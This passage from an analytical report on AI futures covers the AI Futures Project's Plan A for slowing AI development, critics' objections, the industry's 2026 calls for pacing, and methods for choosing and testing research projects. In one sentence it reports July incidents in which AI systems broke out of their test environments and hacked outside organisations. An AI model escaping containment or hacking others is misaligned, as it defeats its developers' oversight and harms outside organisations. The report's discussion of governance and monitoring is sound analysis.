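With 1.5 per cent of the chips, k is about 67. Thomas Larsen puts s at 6, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8, in *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's list of suggestions for further work. An explosion that would take one year with all the chips would then take about 26 years, with an interval from 10 to 44. But in August, Kokotajlo guessed that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow AI research by a factor of only about 3. If s is 3, the explosion would take seven years, less than the plan needs. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and the authors' own model of covert projects is more detailed than this formula, but the difference could decide whether a ten-year deal is safe.

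The need for **people who can understand published research** is easy to overlook. Kokotajlo expects transparency to let scientists around the world notice unsafe methods and argue about them. But mathematicians can download Alpöge's whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it. If AI systems do most of the research in the 2030s, people could miss the dangerous part even if all of it is published. Researchers could start testing this now by hiding a harmful change in the records of a small training run, giving the records to several teams, and counting how many find it with and without help from AI.

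Kokotajlo says Plan A could go ahead without a way to destroy the new data centres, but with more risk, so having one is a contributing condition rather than a necessary one. He also regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the treaty with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because China's progress relies on American progress. The treaty could therefore come later than in the story.

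### Objections and replies

The most fundamental worry is that better algorithms will make limits on chips useless. In a discussion following the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic expected researchers to find a way to train superhuman AI on modest hardware and wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research, almost the opposite of total transparency. One of the authors replied that Plan A already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were political will for them.

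A reply in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden breakthroughs requiring little computing power have been rare, and that only a large increase in research effort would change this. However, Plan A includes such an increase, since billions of expert-level AI systems would be doing research by the late 2030s. Monitoring might keep most of their effort on alignment, but the record of human researchers is a weak guide to what these systems would find.

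Other critics would rather limit hardware. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought calls the extra chips that Plan A allows "dry tinder". If the deal broke down after the world had built 100 times as much computing power, the race would resume at a much faster pace. The formula for covert projects, applied to this increase in computing power, gives a speedup of 9 times if s is 3 and 36 times if s is 6. Larsen takes the point seriously and wants someone to write a version of Plan A that limits chips instead of algorithms, which he thinks would be easier to enforce.

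Another critic wants to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, so that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years. The critic wrote a short scenario to show why regulating algorithms would fail. In it, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI slightly smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because of a dispute about fish near an ocean data centre. By the time the regulator raises the matter, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The critic is using scenario scrutiny against the people who invented it, and the story makes the bureaucratic problem more convincing than an abstract complaint would. One of the authors replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better. This author's main concern was that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be far more powerful in a world where nobody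 else had many.

A longer pause would also allow more time for alignment, but the authors doubt it would last. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before lapsing, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If the deal is likely to end, it is better to use the time to make progress than to return to the same race later. Someone who expects a stable deal, or thinks that expert-level AI won't help much with safety, has good reason to prefer Plan S.

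In case the treaty collapses, the authors propose "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the data centres built under the deal. As a low-tech backup, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could easily seize the other's. The owners would presumably destroy their own chips rather than let them be seized. The plan's weakness is that a leader might hesitate until it was too late, because destroying the chips would cut off most people's income. By then the chips would support most of the economy, and the citizen's dividend rises and falls with computing power.

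Semafor found the plan a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed for the sake of humanity. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion, and hoped that more politically skilled people would build on it. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the candidates in the story never consider taking over the AI companies, although that might be popular. The researcher Richard Ngo objects to the talk of a race with China, because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo thinks Ngo may be right.

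### How likely the authors thought adoption was

The authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. In the Lawfare interview on 3 August, the host, Kevin Frazier, reported that Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the full-speed race, from 30 to 20 per cent.

Frazier linked the change to events in July, when AI systems broke out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. The best-known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo was also encouraged that about 1,000 AI company employees had called for the government to be able to slow development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly agreed.

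Only three of the ten points that Plan D lost went to Plan A, so most of the change was towards other ways of slowing down. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. With an 18 per cent chance of adoption, the chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe is about 0.18 × 0.85, or 15 per cent. He recommends Plan A because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

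### What happened after July 2026

Readers can check some of the conditions against later events. Plan A came out before those events, but so did the July incidents, and AI was improving quickly, so the timing doesn't show that Plan A caused any of them.

Political will grew first inside the companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter dated 28 July, employees asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter eventually had more than 1,100 signatures. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project.

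In November, Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would take about 40 to 60 such waits to delay superintelligence by ten years. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposal is much closer to Plan C than to Plan A.

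On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a proposal closer to Plan A's moving ceiling. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Plan A needs a ceiling that both countries can measure, so its list of conditions should include a reliable test of capability, which researchers could start working on now.

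The government was less receptive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. A president who shared this view would be unlikely to propose Plan A, even if the companies wanted it.

A slowdown also faced a legal obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that public support for slowing down from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts who responded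 opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Under Plan A, governments would set the limits, so companies would have less need to agree among themselves. The limits Altman and Brockman propose depend on such an agreement, which companies may be reluctant to make while the lawsuit is unresolved. Neither their proposal nor Amodei's legislation would by itself let the United States check what happens in a Chinese data centre. Two AI Futures Project posts in November dealt with the smaller verification problem of how companies could disclose, in a form others can check, what share of their chips they use for research.

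## Choosing which conditions to research

Plan A depends on at least eleven conditions, counting a reliable test of AI capability, and the two mathematical futures for 2040 depend on five. A research group can't work on all of them, so it has to choose one or two targets. A condition that is essential to a future can still be a poor target if nobody can influence it or if several well-funded teams are already working on it. Six questions help a group choose.

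| Question | A reason to reject the condition |
|---|---|
| How much does it change the outcome? | The future is about as likely without it |
| Can research change it? | It depends on events that researchers can't influence |
| Who else is working on it? | Another team will probably finish first |
| How soon does the chance to act close? | Somebody will make the decision before there are any results |
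| How many futures does it help? | It matters only in one future, which looks unlikely |
| Could it also help an unwanted future? | It would do more harm there than good elsewhere |

A group with a long list of conditions can start by scoring them quickly. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. The experts scored areas from 1 to 5 on importance (how likely the work is to reduce harm significantly) and on tractability (whether $10 million could buy significant progress). The researchers encouraged them to score only areas they knew well. This makes the scores better informed, but people who have spent years on a subject may also overrate it. A 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as a 2, so multiplying the scores can mislead. Scores like these can help a group cut 50 conditions to five, and after that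 it should switch to probabilities.

The first pass should also be quick. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines a one-year fellowship with 300 applicants who each spend a day applying, which together uses more research time than the fellowship pays for. If ten people spend three days choosing a project that will take one person a month, the choice likewise takes more working time than the project.

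### A worked calculation

In this invented example, a project would raise the chance of a condition from 20 to 30 per cent. The future has a 50 per cent chance with the condition and a 10 per cent chance without it. The project's gain is the change in the chance of the condition, multiplied by the condition's effect on the future:

(0.30 − 0.20) × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.04

The project raises the chance of that future from 18 to 22 per cent, a gain of 4 percentage points. Small changes to the estimates would change this result a lot.

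| Change to the estimates | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 × 0.40 | 4 points |
| The project raises the condition only to 25% | 0.05 × 0.40 | 2 points |
| The future has only a 30% chance with the condition | 0.10 × 0.20 | 2 points |
| Both of these | 0.05 × 0.20 | 1 point |
| The project raises the condition to 40%, and the future has a 90% chance with it | 0.20 × 0.80 | 16 points |

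Neither difference is ever wrong by more than a factor of two, but the gain ranges from 1 point to 16.

Working out the point at which the ranking of two projects changes is often more useful than the ranking itself. Suppose a rival project would add 3 points. The original project is better only if it raises the chance of the condition by more than 7.5 points. Hardly anyone could tell in advance whether a project will raise it by 7 points or 10, so the group should treat the two projects as tied and choose the cheaper one, or the one it would learn more from.

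The 4 points also assume that nobody else would do the work and that it will finish in time. If there is a 60 per cent chance that another team would do the same thing, the project makes a difference only in the other 40 per cent of cases. If it also has only a 70 per cent chance of finishing before universities settle their hiring rules, and the two chances are independent, the gain is:

0.10 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.70 ≈ 0.011

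That is about 1 point, so a rival project that adds 3 points and has no competitors would now be better. MacAskill's Forethought essay discusses the ownership of resources in space, a topic that does well on both counts. Few experts work on it, so there are few people to persuade. He also thinks there may be only a few years between people realising that large-scale space settlement is coming and the settlement itself, which is a reason to start early.

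Finally, the group subtracts any help the project gives to an unwanted future. If wider access to AI tools added 3 points to a wanted future and 2 points to an unwanted one, and the unwanted future were twice as bad as the wanted one is good, the total would be 3 − (2 × 2), or −1, a net harm. MacAskill expects some of the actions he lists to turn out to be harmful on closer study, and suggests a shallow investigation of each area before anyone commits to it.

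### One future or several

Some conditions matter a great deal in one future, while others matter a little in many. The table gives invented gains, in percentage points, for two projects in three possible worlds.

| World | Software that shortens AI proofs | Training people to test explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies publish their proofs | 12 | 4 |
| AI companies keep their proofs secret | 0 | 4 |
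| Governments restrict AI that works on proofs | 0 | 4 |

The software has the higher expected gain if the chance of the first world is more than one in three, so a group that can't say whether that chance is 25 or 45 per cent can't rank the projects by expected gain. It can instead look for a robust choice, one that does reasonably well in every future it can't rule out.

However, "reasonably well" can be defined in more than one way. If the group wants the best result in the worst case, it should choose the training, which gains 4 points whatever happens. If it wants to limit its regret (the gap between what it gained and what it could have gained), it should choose the software, because its regret would be at most 4 points, compared with 8 for the training. The worst-case rule suits a group that must achieve something, while the regret rule suits one that would hate to miss a big opportunity.

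Splitting the money, with two-thirds for software and one-third for training, can reduce the largest regret to about 2.7 points. This only works if each project's benefit is proportional to its funding, and a computer program that is two-thirds finished may have no benefit at all.

MacAskill gives another reason to favour broad projects. He suggests that the value of the future may be the *product* of how well humanity does on several independent challenges, which would make an action that helps with many of them especially valuable. The advantage of breadth can be modest, though. If humanity scores 50 per cent on each of four challenges, the product is 6.25 per cent. Adding 25 points to one challenge raises it to 9.4 per cent, while spreading the same 25 points evenly over all four raises it to 10.0 per cent. In this example, a broad project would lose its advantage if it added noticeably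 fewer points in total than the narrow one.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* makes a robust choice of this kind. It finds that tools for knowledge and coordination, which help people reason, forecast and negotiate, would be useful in nearly every vision it surveys. For example, communities with different values need these tools in order to coexist, and people who want to postpone permanent decisions need them in order to learn more in the meantime. The survey recommends such tools as a "strong default" for anyone who doesn't know which vision is right.

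This advice is good but covers only part of the choice. The survey gives specific reasons for four of its five clusters and none for preference extrapolation, in which AI works out what people would want. It also compares only positive visions. A tool that makes negotiation easier could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. Before choosing a tool, a group should therefore ask who would use it in the futures the group wants to avoid. A program that lets anyone check a claim is probably safer than one that helps its owner win arguments.

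### What it is worth to find out first

Sometimes the best project is one that shows which other project to choose. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the largest reduction in expected losses that a signal allows, compared with the best fixed choice without it.

Suppose a funder is thinking of paying mathematicians to test explanations. The programme is worth 10 units if specialists can absorb explanations of hard AI proofs in a day, and loses 5 units if they can't. The funder thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that they can. Paying for the programme now has an expected value of:

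0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1

The funder could run a small trial first. It has an even chance of going well, which would raise the estimated chance of success from 40 per cent to 70, or badly, which would lower it to 10. After a good result, the programme is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 5.5 units. After a bad one, the funder cancels it and loses nothing. The expected value with the trial is half of 5.5, or 2.75 units, compared with 1 unit without it, so the trial is worth up to 1.75 units.

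A weaker trial might only move the funder's estimate from 40 per cent to 45 or 35. The programme has a positive expected value whenever the chance is above one in three, so the funder would go ahead either way and the trial would have no value to the funder.

*CruxBench* (2026) uses the value of information to test whether AI models can think of good "cruxes", intermediate questions whose answers would shift beliefs about a later outcome. The beliefs have to satisfy a simple rule. If p is the present probability of the outcome, q is the chance that the answer to the crux is yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the outcome after a yes and a no, then:

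p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

For the funder's first trial, the average estimate after the result is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, which equals the estimate before the trial, as it should. If a group expects a study to raise its estimate whatever the result, either it has made a mistake or it should raise the estimate now, without paying for the study.

### A target for mathematics

The next table applies these questions to the five conditions for the future in which every theorem has a tested explanation. The entries are rough judgments.

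| Condition | Effect on the wanted future | Can research change it? | Who else is working on it? | When does the chance close? | Could it help the unwanted future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results that a program can check | Large, but likely to be met anyway | Yes | AI companies and many mathematicians | Not soon | Yes, it is necessary there too |
| Capacity to review explanations | Large | Slowly, because universities set workloads | Probably few people | In the early 2030s | Hardly |
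| Rewards for explanation | Moderate | Yes, with willing organisers | Some conferences | Soon, while organisers are changing their rules | Only if explaining becomes a formality |
| Access to AI tools | It depends on the rewards | Somewhat | AI companies and funders | Unclear | Yes |
| Explanations that a specialist can absorb in a day | Large | Unknown, but a trial could show | Many people work on proofs, and probably few test readers | Fairly soon, before reviewers and rules depend on the answer | Only if fluent explanations fool people |

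Checkable results and access to AI tools are poor first choices because they could also help bring about the unwanted future, and AI companies are already working on them.

The other three conditions are reasonable targets, but **explanations that a specialist can absorb in a day** should come first, because the other two depend on them. If nobody can write such explanations for hard proofs, universities would be paying reviewers who fail their tests, and journals would be rewarding something that authors can't produce. The trial with 20 recent proofs suggested earlier would be a good start. It would also show how long reviewers need, which affects how many would be needed.

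This target helps in other futures too. Plan A relies on scientists noticing dangerous methods in published AI research. They are more likely to notice them if someone has worked out how to explain machine-made work to specialists.

Similar projects exist, but this one is still worth doing. The Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds computer science research, has given $250,000 to a UCLA team that includes Terence Tao for an AI system that does mathematics more like people do. It has also given $200,000 to a Stanford team that is turning 100,000 scientific papers into interactive AI agents. Both projects could produce better explanations, but neither is described as testing whether readers understand them. If another group published such a test, rewards for explanation would become the better target, especially while conferences are still changing their rules.

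### From scenarios and milestones to projects

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) derives its research questions from scenarios. Its authors are the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course of AI. They describe four ways the world could respond to advanced AI:

- Countries build an "off switch", the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it.
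- The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.
- Governments mostly leave AI companies alone.
- Rival countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to sabotage it.

For each scenario, the team asks what preconditions would make it viable, what its main difficulties are, and how to reduce them. This produces about 400 research questions. The team labels those that are too vague to be projects, those that nobody can make much progress on yet, and those that suit the US government or AI companies better. It also marks about 40 per cent, or around 160, as especially important. That is still far too many for one team, and the labels don't rank them.

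A table showing which main questions matter in which scenario is more helpful. For example, forecasting what AI models will be able to do is relevant to all four scenarios, so it is a good choice whichever one occurs. Another question is how a US project might use AI to gain a decisive advantage over other countries. The team considers such a project extremely dangerous and wants to make it slightly safer, but a good answer could also make the project more tempting.

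The team's later work included the scenario it had preferred from the start. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a deal in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training and ban dangerous research. They accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. On the simple calculation, this makes the expected gain small. But having a draft ready could be very valuable, because political will can appear suddenly after an accident and governments would then have little time to write an agreement.

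Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, chose 18 milestones instead of questions. They interviewed about two dozen experts and described what AI *could* do for society with directed effort, rather than predicting what it *would* do if left to the market. One milestone is an aide that tells scientists which new papers matter and how those papers add to the scientists' existing knowledge. "Research targets are not product announcements", they wrote, although they expected people to reach many of the milestones within three to five years.

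They proposed prizes of at least $1 million for reaching the milestones and worked out the rules for one, which would reward a course that helps low-paid workers learn a valuable skill. In the United States, full-time workers earning up to $30,000 a year would have to raise their income by at least $15,000 after three to six months of training. At least half of those who start must finish, at least half of those who finish must get the increase, and there must be at least 100 successes. These rules are specific enough for judges to check, but they don't require a comparison group, so a course could win partly because wages were rising anyway.

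Andy Konwinski, one of the nine authors, founded the Laude Institute, which turned the paper into a competition called Moonshots. It opened in June 2025 and covered science, healthcare, civic discourse and retraining workers (Laude Institute, *moonshots one*). The institute received 125 proposals and chose eight teams in April 2026. Each got $250,000 and six months to produce a vision paper, a working prototype, a plan for a larger laboratory, and a benchmark with a prize attached (Laude Institute, *Moonshots*). The grants therefore came before the prizes, which the teams had to set up themselves. In November, the Center for Edge Medicine (2026) announced that it was one of four winning laboratories and would receive $10 million over several years to extend healthcare beyond the clinic.

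### Do the scores only dress up opinions?

A sceptic could say that people choose their favourite project first and find the numbers afterwards. Anyone who wants a project to win can raise its estimated effect from 40 points to 60, and nobody can prove the new figure wrong. The published agendas give the sceptic some support. The Technical Governance Team favoured a halt before it listed its questions, and then drafted an agreement for one. At least four people who co-wrote the 2024 paper sat on the committee that chose the Moonshots winners. Bak-Coleman argues that the competition's topics lean towards research that industry prefers, such as retraining workers. He also reports that the competition received $17.25 million of public money, although Cuéllar and colleagues had wanted philanthropists to pay.

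The best argument for scoring projects is that it helps people find where they disagree. Suppose one person thinks a project would add 4 points to the chance of a preferable future and another thinks it would add only 1. If both expect the project to raise the chance of the condition by 10 points, they must disagree about how much the condition would raise the chance of that future. The first person's estimate is 40 points and the second's is 10. They can then look for evidence about that effect instead of arguing about the whole project. If they agree on every probability and still rank the projects differently, they probably want different futures, and more data is unlikely to help.

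This works only if people keep their original estimates, even when they change their minds after seeing the totals. It also helps to have the person who least likes the winning project choose new figures that seem reasonable. If one small change makes the project lose, the scores were not a strong reason to choose it.

A group can't score a condition that nobody put on the list. Bak-Coleman's complaint is partly about this problem. The organisers had chosen the four areas before any team applied, so even perfectly fair scoring of the 125 proposals would not have added a fifth. People outside the group, including those who would live with the results, should therefore be able to add conditions before the scoring starts.

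## Running the action research and revising the picture

To find out whether a specialist can absorb the explanation of a hard AI proof in a day, somebody has to write explanations and test them on specialists. The psychologist Kurt Lewin described this kind of work in *Action Research and Minority Problems* (1946) as a spiral of repeated planning, action and fact-finding about the result. He was working with people who wanted to improve relations between ethnic and religious groups in American towns but often couldn't tell whether their efforts did any good.

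Later researchers usually name four steps: plan, act, observe and reflect. In the trial with 20 recent proofs, authors and readers would first agree on the proofs and on what counts as passing the test. The readers would then study the explanations for a day each, and the group would record who passed and where people got stuck. If most failures came from unfamiliar definitions, the group might decide to open every explanation in the next round with a worked example.

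The people affected work as co-researchers, helping to choose the questions and interpret the answers. In *Enhancing clinical practice through action research*, a study of two hospital departments, nurses took part from the first plans to the final evaluation. One research question was whether participating made the co-researchers more competent. The project ran from June 2020 to February 2024. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double about 12 times during a project that long, so a group working on AI needs much shorter cycles.

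Participation also affects what researchers hear. *Participatory, not Punitive* (Seki, Vijay and Kotturi, 2026) describes workshops in which graduate design students wrote ten recommendations for AI policy at their university. Two students led the sessions and no faculty were present. Participants gradually admitted to using AI in ways that broke course rules, and they objected to having to disclose their AI use when their teachers didn't. A doctoral student may be just as reluctant to tell a supervisor that the supervisor's explanation made no sense, so someone other than the supervisor should collect the test results.

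Co-researchers can be hard to find, especially people who can read the hardest proofs. *Participatory AI* (2025), which compares several Scandinavian projects, reports that industrial workers had little time for creative sessions because their employers were short of staff.

### How futures studies took up action research

In 2006 the futurist Sohail Inayatullah published an account of "anticipatory action learning". *Linking Foresight and Action* (Ramos, 2017) traces the approach to participatory action research in development work, to futures studies, and to Reg Revans, who described learning as programmed knowledge plus questioning. Inayatullah changed "questioning" to "questioning the future". A group starts with the future it takes for granted, which he calls a used future, and asks who gains from it. The group then discusses possible, probable and preferred futures and decides what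 to do. This kind of action research therefore used the cone's classes long before anyone applied it to present-day AI.

Ramos proposes a broader "futures action research" and borrows three levels of inquiry from other action researchers.

| Level | Who is learning | In the trial with 20 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| First person | The researcher, about their own assumptions | The organiser writes down beforehand why she thinks proofs are hard to read |
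| Second person | A group that meets and acts together | Authors and readers test the explanations and change them |
| Third person | A large community whose members mostly never meet | Specialists around the world try the revised explanations and report back |

Ramos wants researchers to look for places where the levels contradict each other as well as places where they support each other. The organiser may believe that length is the problem, while the readers in her trial blame missing motivation and most specialists elsewhere never open the file. She would have missed the other two explanations if she had relied only on her own experience.

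Ramos's cycle has four stages: anticipate, design, connect and evolve. People start with an idea of what would be possible and worth having, build a first version, show it to users (including some they didn't have in mind), and then adapt it or abandon it. Ramos compares this to the rapid cycles of software development. "Anticipate" can mean little more than having a good idea, so a group that has already drawn a scenario cone and worked out enabling conditions starts with more than the cycle requires.

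In 2017 Ramos thought that the combination was still emerging, with only a handful of coherent examples. Many projects since then have ended with a plan rather than action. Farrow (2022), in *Determining the human to AI workforce ratio*, asked 110 people from 36 organisations to imagine workplaces in 2040, from one with no AI to one with no humans. The participants chose 80 consequences to avoid and 53 to amplify. Participants in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) went from visions to an action plan and a list of research questions in three sessions.

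Encheva's *Resisting The Frame of Inevitability* describes a series of workshops that goes one step further. In the first workshop, university teachers explore four what-if universities. In the second, they design assignments to try out in their existing courses. The organisers have run the series ten times. Planning a trial in a real course is about the minimum for the method in this report, because a condition that nobody tests in a real setting is still a guess.

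### What a controlled experiment does better

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on training people to use AI. All participants take a test, the researchers randomly choose who gets a short training programme, and then everyone takes a second test that only partly overlaps with the first. The researchers decide in advance which background factors to adjust for. If the trained people improve more, the training is very probably the reason. But the programme has to stay the same throughout, even if the participants can see what is wrong with it.

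Action researchers would fix problems with a programme while studying it. This helps the programme suit the place where they work, but makes it harder to tell what caused the result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda, which runs clinics in Kenya, introduced software that warns clinicians of possible mistakes. Clinicians often ignored the most serious warnings, although a review found that most were sound. Penda therefore coached them and told each one how often they left such warnings unresolved and how they ranked against colleagues. Any difference between clinicians with and without the software now includes the effect of the coaching and rankings, so another clinic that installed only the software could easily see less benefit.

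A comparison group recovers some of the lost certainty. Let A₀ and A₁ be the share of results that people can explain at a conference before and after it adopts a rule, and let B₀ and B₁ be the shares at a similar conference without the rule. The estimated effect is:

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

If the first conference goes from 40 to 55 per cent and the second from 40 to 50, the estimate is 5 points, not 15. This estimate is correct only if the two conferences would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

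Introducing the new rule in stages helps when everybody wants it. Six conferences could draw lots, with two starting each year and the others serving as the comparison until their turn. A new AI model would affect all six at once, so the comparison within each year would still be fair. The drawback is that the last pair has to wait two years.

Before each cycle, the group writes down what it expects and which result would change its mind, which takes almost no effort. If it changes the rule partway through, it writes a new prediction and keeps the old one. These records make it harder to claim afterwards that every outcome was what everyone had hoped for.

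Researchers can combine participatory action research with a non-randomised evaluation. *Quasi-experimental study on the effectiveness and impact of implementing nurse-led 'therapeutic optimisation'* describes a plan to do this on two hospital wards for older people. Each ward also receives two extra experienced nurses, who care for patients directly. Patients might do better simply because there are more nurses, so the evaluation would need to separate the effect of the extra staff from that of the new way of working.

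### Acting out two futures of freelance work

Some conditions don't exist yet, so researchers can only stage them. Salovaara and Vahvelainen (2025), in *Triangulating on Possible Futures*, asked 13 people with some background in business to imagine freelancing five to ten years from now. Each person worked a "morning" for one company and an "afternoon" for another, in random order, judging whether news stories would raise or lower a company's share price.

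In one future, where AI builds the worker's skill, people could form their own view before asking for the AI's opinion, keep notes for themselves and compare their answers with those of colleagues. In the other, where the worker trains a replacement, the AI's opinion was always on the screen, and workers earned points for corrections that would improve the model. The AI was fake in both cases. Salovaara and Vahvelainen had written its recommendations beforehand and made 3 of every 18 wrong on purpose.

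| Result | AI builds the worker's skill | Worker trains a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Average attitude to the system, from 1 to 7 | 5.52 | 4.79 |
| People who felt in control | 9 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| People who saw AI as an opportunity | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Agreement with sensible recommendations | 69% | 75% |
| Agreement with wrong recommendations | 56% | 59% |

The difference in attitude was statistically significant, but the differences in agreement were not. Salovaara and Vahvelainen also count the difference in control as significant (p = 0.03), but this depends on the test. Their p-value is consistent with five people giving different answers for the two futures, all in the same direction. The probability of all five changes going the same way by chance alone is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 per cent.

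Almost everyone welcomed AI in both futures, so that reaction may hold in other futures too. People treated the feedback as a chance to learn only in the first future. In the second, several treated it as a game or took comfort in the thought that their corrections would help many others. Anyone who had staged only one future could have mistaken reactions specific to it for general facts about working with AI. The findings common to both futures also need some caution, because the same people did the same task in each and may simply have liked the task.

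The order of events is probably the most useful detail for a group choosing conditions. Under the first design, people usually judged the story before looking at the AI's view, while under the second, some tried not to look at it so that it wouldn't sway them. A journal could try the first design's order with proofs by asking readers to sketch why a theorem might be true before they open the explanation. But participants accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations under both designs, so feeling in control doesn't prove that someone is judging well. A single session also can't show whether skills fade.

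### A year with AI in cancer care

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that was long enough to look for fading skills. The researchers followed the first year of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans at a hospital group with five sites in North America. The 42 participants were doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (who work out how to aim the radiation). The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which people thought aloud as they worked. Many clinicians at first saw the researchers as agents of the AI that might replace them, so the researchers spent months advising on other projects to earn their trust.

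The system was a success by the usual measures. Planning was 15 per cent faster, the plans looked better and clinicians felt more confident. After a few months, though, some began to worry. One said "My intuition is rusting", and others admitted to accepting suggestions they couldn't explain.

The clinicians asked for help with this, and the researchers added a layer to the software that showed, beside the AI's proposed dose, which colleagues had changed the plan, when and why. Managers couldn't see these records, clinicians could hide their names, and the hospital kept the data apart from performance reviews. Ehsan and colleagues report that the layer helped people rely less blindly on the AI and stay critically engaged, though it solved only part of the problem. They then worked with the clinicians on a broader set of warning signs and remedies, which they also tried with software engineers.

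This is close to a full cycle of action research, because the people affected noticed the problem and helped to shape the response. The evidence that the layer worked is weaker than the evidence that something was wrong. A year of conversations about relying too much on AI could have made clinicians more careful without any new software. If the hospital had introduced the layer at its five sites one at a time, and had asked clinicians to plan a few practice cases without AI at the start and end of the year, it could have checked whether the layer worked and whether clinicians' planning skills had declined.

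The hospital's usual measures missed the problem, and a count of correct theorems would miss it too, so a trial in mathematics has to measure understanding directly.

### The STOC 2027 rules as a trial

STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, is already changing its rules. Its 99-member programme committee debated the changes at length and adopted them by vote. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee fears a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own work. Authors may now submit at most five papers each, and they must give their names, post their papers publicly and submit a video that explains the work. Everyone may use AI and should disclose how.

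The committee calls these rules "experiments" and promises to learn from them for later conferences. Its approach includes the planning and acting steps of action research, though it doesn't use that term, and most committee members will have to follow the rules as authors themselves. Students and the people who use the theorems had less say, which again raises the question of who gains. Observation is the weak part, because the explanation includes no measure of success and no result that would lead the committee to drop a rule.

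It does forecast 1,200 to 1,600 submissions or perhaps many more without new rules, and STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, slightly above that range. This doesn't show that the limit failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have come without it. Other conferences are a poor guide to that number. Submissions rose by 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS, two other theory conferences, but both stopped taking submissions earlier, when AI was less capable. Submissions tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, but it has limits of its own.

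The public list allows a better check, because any paper that the limit kept out should have had an author who was already on five others. If hardly anyone is on exactly five, the limit made little difference, and most of the growth comes from people who each submit one or two. ICLR's limit of one paper for newcomers would then be better targeted, although it would also stop young researchers with two good ideas from submitting both.

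The table suggests a measure for each of the main rules.

| Rule | What to measure | What would count against the rule |
|---|---|---|
| At most five papers per author | How many authors are on exactly five | Hardly anyone is |
| Names and papers are public | Serious errors in a sample of accepted papers, checked in the same way for 2026 and 2027 | As many errors as before |
| Every paper has a video | Whether authors can answer questions that their video doesn't cover | Authors of good videos fail as often as authors of poor ones |
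| Authors disclose their use of AI | Whether disclosures match what authors say in confidential interviews | Many authors leave out important uses |

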